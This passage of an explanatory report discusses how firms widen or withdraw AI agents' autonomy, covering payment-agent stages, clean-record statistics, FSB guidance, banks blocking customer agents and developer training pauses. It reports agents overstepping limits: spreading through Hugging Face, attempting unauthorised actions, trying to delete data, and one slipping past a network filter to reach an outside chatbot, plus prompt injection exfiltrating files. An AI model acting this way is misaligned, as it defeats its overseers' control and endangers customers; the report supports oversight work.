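| Intrusion | Spread to more machines | Copied data and stolen credentials | Complete |
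| Incident response | Outages from wrongly isolated systems | Wiped data | Limitable |

The last column is a judgement based on how each kind of harm happens, and individual cases will differ. Stopping the agent can't undo a single irreversible payment of $100,000, so payments of that size need a decision beforehand. Stopping it is more useful against a long run of small payments.

In trading, each order may execute in a fraction of a second, but the large losses come from positions that keep growing. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. If the loss built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Five minutes gives staff little time to understand a fault, so the stop has to be triggered automatically, like the five-second trading pause that ended the market's fall in May 2010.

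An intrusion can take hours to spread, as it did at Hugging Face. Stopping it in the first hour can protect many machines, but cannot undo the theft of data. Wu and colleagues tested a system that reports changes after each command so that the agent can undo them. Harm still occurred in 21.2% of their programming tasks, which is no better than the 19.7% without any approval. They attribute this result to credentials that nobody can recall once sent.

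In incident response, waiting for approval gives the intruder more time, while staff can reconnect a wrongly isolated machine as soon as they notice the mistake. It therefore makes sense to let the agent isolate machines under monitoring but require approval before it wipes one.

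## When to widen an agent's autonomy and when to withdraw it

A company that approves every payment its agent proposes will eventually consider no longer reviewing each one, because reviewers are expensive and months without a mistake seem to justify the change. Whether it should depends on how much harm the agent could do with the added autonomy and how much evidence its record provides that it is reliable.

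### Widening one part at a time

The owner can start by ranking each use of an agent on three things: how much the agent would do without a person's decision, how hard it would be for staff to undo a mistake, and how far the damage could spread. A high rank on any one of them calls for caution, even if the job is minor. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, says in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that an agent doing an unimportant task may still have access to a lot of sensitive data and could do significant harm if it acts outside its limits.

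The safest start is advice only, where the agent recommends and people act. The owner then widens one part of the grant at a time and decides beforehand what would reverse each step. For a payment agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the step widens | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments for staff to send | Nothing (advice only) | – |
| 2 | Send each payment once a manager approves it | Irreversible actions | It submits a payment to an account not on file |
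| 3 | Send payments under $500 without approval | Steps between reviews | A later check finds any misdirected payment |
| 4 | Pay newly added suppliers too | Permissions | A new supplier turns out to be false |
| 5 | Settle mismatched invoices as it sees fit | Freedom of method | It settles one in a way the manager would have refused |

If misdirected payments appear after stage 3, the owner knows which change to undo first.

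The FSB reports that financial firms often try AI in non-critical operations first and move to critical ones as they "gain comfort with use". Comfort is a weak test, because people also grow comfortable with a system that has avoided failures only by luck. The FSB generally prefers performance thresholds that a firm sets before it sees the results, though it concedes that this is harder for agents. A manager whose agent has saved money for six months has a reason to explain away one bad payment, and a written threshold makes that harder.

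Withdrawing an agent's autonomy also has to be practical. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the loss of workforce skills among the risks that the FSB identifies. A company may keep a faulty agent running if none of its staff can still process invoices by hand.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent's true rate of harm per run is *p*, its chance of completing *n* comparable runs without a harmful action is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* such runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

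| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmful runs this still permits at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 a year |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the owner cannot tell that from the record. As a rule of thumb, ruling out more than one harmful run a month takes about three clean months at the same volume. Even one harmful run in 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, which allows for up to 16 harmful runs a day.

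If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, an error rate bound of 1 in 1,000 still allows ten bad payments a day. If no payment can exceed $500, those ten cost at most $5,000. If the owner raises the limit to $5,000, the same error rate allows losses of up to $50,000 a day.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that any harm would have been noticed. If the company's checks catch only half of the harmful payments, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 1 harmful payment in 500, or 20 a day. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 invoices came from 40 suppliers and the agent handles all of a supplier's invoices alike, the record is closer to 40 tests than to 3,000, and is consistent with the agent mishandling up to about 7% of suppliers.

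Advice-only work is a low-risk way to build a record of an agent's performance, because staff can count its errors before any of them takes effect. They have to record a failure whenever they correct a draft. The payments that went out reflect the reviewers' work as well as the agent's, so they are a poor measure of the agent alone.

The trial cases must also resemble the real work. The FSB describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently beat the old one in tests, and the bank found that the training data did not represent production data.

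### When an old record stops counting

An agent's track record applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. In Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and auditing, advises companies to reassess their controls whenever they update the model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or give the agent a broader mandate. He would scale each reassessment to the risk of the change.

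When the owner switches to a new model, none of the earlier runs are strictly comparable. Newer models are often better, but not in every respect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stayed within its limits more often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but less often in AISI's. The owner can rebuild part of the record by running the new model on saved cases in a sandbox, which might take one night for three thousand old invoices. Saved cases work less well for long tasks, because the agent's early choices determine what it sees later. They also contain no attacks invented since they were saved.

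The FSB warns that outside providers may replace the model behind a product without adequate notice, so the owner may not know that it has changed. A company that relies on an agent's clean record therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice before a change.

A new tool can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. An agent that reads customer files can do little with them if it can only write to an internal folder. If it is also given a web browser, an injected instruction can make it send the files elsewhere, a risk that was not tested in any of its earlier runs.

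Attackers can make an agent's clean record obsolete even when the owner changes nothing. Suppose they target 1% of runs. A record of 3,000 clean runs then includes only about 30 attacks, too few to rule out a success rate of roughly one attack in ten. If attackers later target 20% of runs, up to 2% of all runs could end in harm, or 200 a day out of 10,000. Widening the agent's autonomy can itself lead to more attacks, because an agent that pays $5,000 without approval is a more attractive target than one that pays $500. The record used to justify the higher limit was collected under the lower one, when attackers had less to gain.

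### The case for letting a defender's agent act alone

In cyber defence, a slow decision can be more dangerous than a fast one, even though all this favours moving slowly. The FSB notes that some advanced models find and exploit software flaws on their own, which greatly shortens the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack. It tells firms to assess whether they can still install security updates fast enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread to several groups of machines within 13 hours, and a security team may need several of those hours just to triage the alert.

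Human reviewers make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between the agent's errors and theirs, with the damage from waiting added to theirs.

For each action, the owner can compare the cost of waiting for approval with the cost of acting on a false alarm. Suppose that 8% of alerts are real and that waiting allows each real intrusion to do another $50,000 of damage. Waiting then costs an average of $4,000 per alert. If the agent isolates a laptop immediately, each false alarm costs $200 in lost work, or an average of $184 per alert, so the agent should act first and report afterwards. If it isolates the payroll server, a false alarm might cost $100,000, or an average of $92,000 per alert, so a person should decide. On these figures, the agent should isolate a machine automatically if doing so wrongly would cost less than about $4,300. The threshold would be higher if reviewers also dismissed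 some real alerts.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that 8% of alerts are real. An attacker who learns that the agent isolates machines automatically can fake signs of intrusion on healthy ones and cause the company to shut down its own network. If the fake alerts reduce the share of real ones to one in a thousand, waiting costs $50 per alert, and isolating even a laptop is no longer worth it. The owner can limit the damage by capping how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour and by having each isolation expire unless a person confirms it.

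Measured gains from wider autonomy are much rarer than arguments for it. The FSB states that AI can detect attacks faster than human analysts and with fewer false positives, but gives no figures with the claim. One of its case studies does include figures. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes this case, in which a bank's agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier.

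Fraud may have fallen partly for other reasons, since the bank compared two periods and had no similar group without the agent. The result also supports a particular kind of autonomy, in which the bank's fraud team approves every rule before it goes live. The team decides once per rule instead of once per transaction, which keeps the speed without giving the agent the final say. This approach suits fraud detection, where a rule can wait a day for approval, better than responding to a live intrusion.

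### What the Financial Stability Board asks for

The FSB's draft set out 12 practices. Four concern governance across the organisation, such as the board's responsibility for AI strategy. The other eight apply to each use of AI, from its first risk assessment to its retirement, and include human oversight, cybersecurity and the management of outside suppliers.

Much of the draft's guidance on agents is familiar to security engineers. Firms should give each agent its own identifier and the minimum access it needs, define which actions it may never take and which need approval, and limit its contact with outside systems until they are confident it can handle them safely. For payments, the draft suggests having one or two people approve those above a certain value, and having a person carry out the payment so that the agent has no direct access to the payment system. Some banks already certify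 an agent for use within set boundaries and record those boundaries in an inventory.

Firms should also define performance-based triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another, and investigate when approvers consistently accept an agent's recommendations without changes. A company that did both would learn whether a clean approval record reflects good payments or inattentive reviewers.

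None of these practices is binding. The FSB calls them a menu and strongly encourages boards to refer to them, but it leaves firms to adapt them to their size and risk. It does not say what value should trigger approval or how many clean runs justify giving an agent more autonomy. Orrick (2026), a law firm, adds that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier (the most capable) models, although some of them would help. This leaves a gap for banks whose agents run on such models.

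The FSB received more than 120 responses from banks, insurers, technology companies, consumer groups and private individuals. The GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks, but asked the FSB to keep it principles-based and warned against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), in its *Response to Consultation*, called the treatment fair and balanced. Both welcomed the recognition that failing to adopt AI also carries risks, and the IIF wanted explicit mention of defensive uses such as cybersecurity and fraud detection.

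A fixed payment limit that suits a global bank could ruin a small credit union, so the industry has a point about prescriptive rules. A rule can instead require each firm to set its own limit and to write down in advance what would make it lower that limit.

The final version appeared on 15 October 2026 and is still voluntary. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened the parts on agents, citing the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they bring. The FSB now says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The draft had already asked firms to require approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's defined scope, so the call for triggers mostly sharpens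 an existing recommendation. DIGIT also reports a case study in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB also dropped a line advising firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts. A manager can reasonably expect a clerk who has been careful with small payments to be careful with large ones, but an agent's clean record on small payments gives much less reason to expect the same.

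Cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) reached a similar view. They found that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, and that an attacker who takes over an agent gains any excessive privileges it has, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*.

### Banks that shut out their customers' agents

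A week after the FSB's final report, news broke that several large US banks were blocking outside AI agents that customers had let into their accounts, often by handing over their usernames and passwords. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* traces the story to Axios, which reported on 22 October that some agents inside customer accounts had attempted actions beyond their instructions. Reuters confirmed the restrictions through two people familiar with them.

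The trigger was more a risk than a loss, as no confirmed report showed customers losing money. Morgan Stanley, which blocked outside agents from its platforms, said it had not observed any rogue ones there. A banking source cautioned that an agent's access is not automatically unauthorised if the customer chose to share the password.

An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank. Staff cannot supervise an agent they cannot identify, and the password lets it do anything the customer can, even if the customer meant it to do less. Blocking these agents is therefore easier to defend than blocking a bank's own agent, whose permissions the bank controls.

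Most of the banks withdrew agents' ability to act on accounts but kept some ability to read them. Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but customers can still share limited information through approved providers. Charles Schwab, a broker, blocks unauthorised agents "in the 'tens and twenties' each week", according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. It is developing connections that would let agents check balances and do research but not move money. Read access is less harmful, but it still carries risk because nobody can take back a leaked transaction history.

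Wider access seems to depend on two things that do not yet exist: a reliable way for an agent to prove who authorised it and for what, and agreement on who pays for a mistake. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, told Daly that banks are right to restrict agents until the agents have credentials that prove their authorisation. Bank of America is working on liability rules and wants a person to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

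The banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away from payments. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that an agent could automatically move a customer's idle cash to whichever bank pays the most interest, draining the cheap deposits that banks lend from. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweep tool. The security argument is sound without this commercial motive, but the motive gives banks a reason to keep the restrictions after the security problem is solved. Publishing a condition for lifting them would help customers distinguish security concerns from commercial ones.

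### Developers that paused their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew autonomy after harm had occurred. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

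OpenAI soon paused again. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run began, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, the safeguards in place after the first pause had not blocked every route to outside systems.

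OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Withdrawing autonomy before release is far less disruptive than withdrawing it after customers have built their work around the agent.

OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check that confidence. A condition such as 30,000 clean runs in a sandbox, with testers actively trying to help the agent escape, would let them see whether the company had met it.
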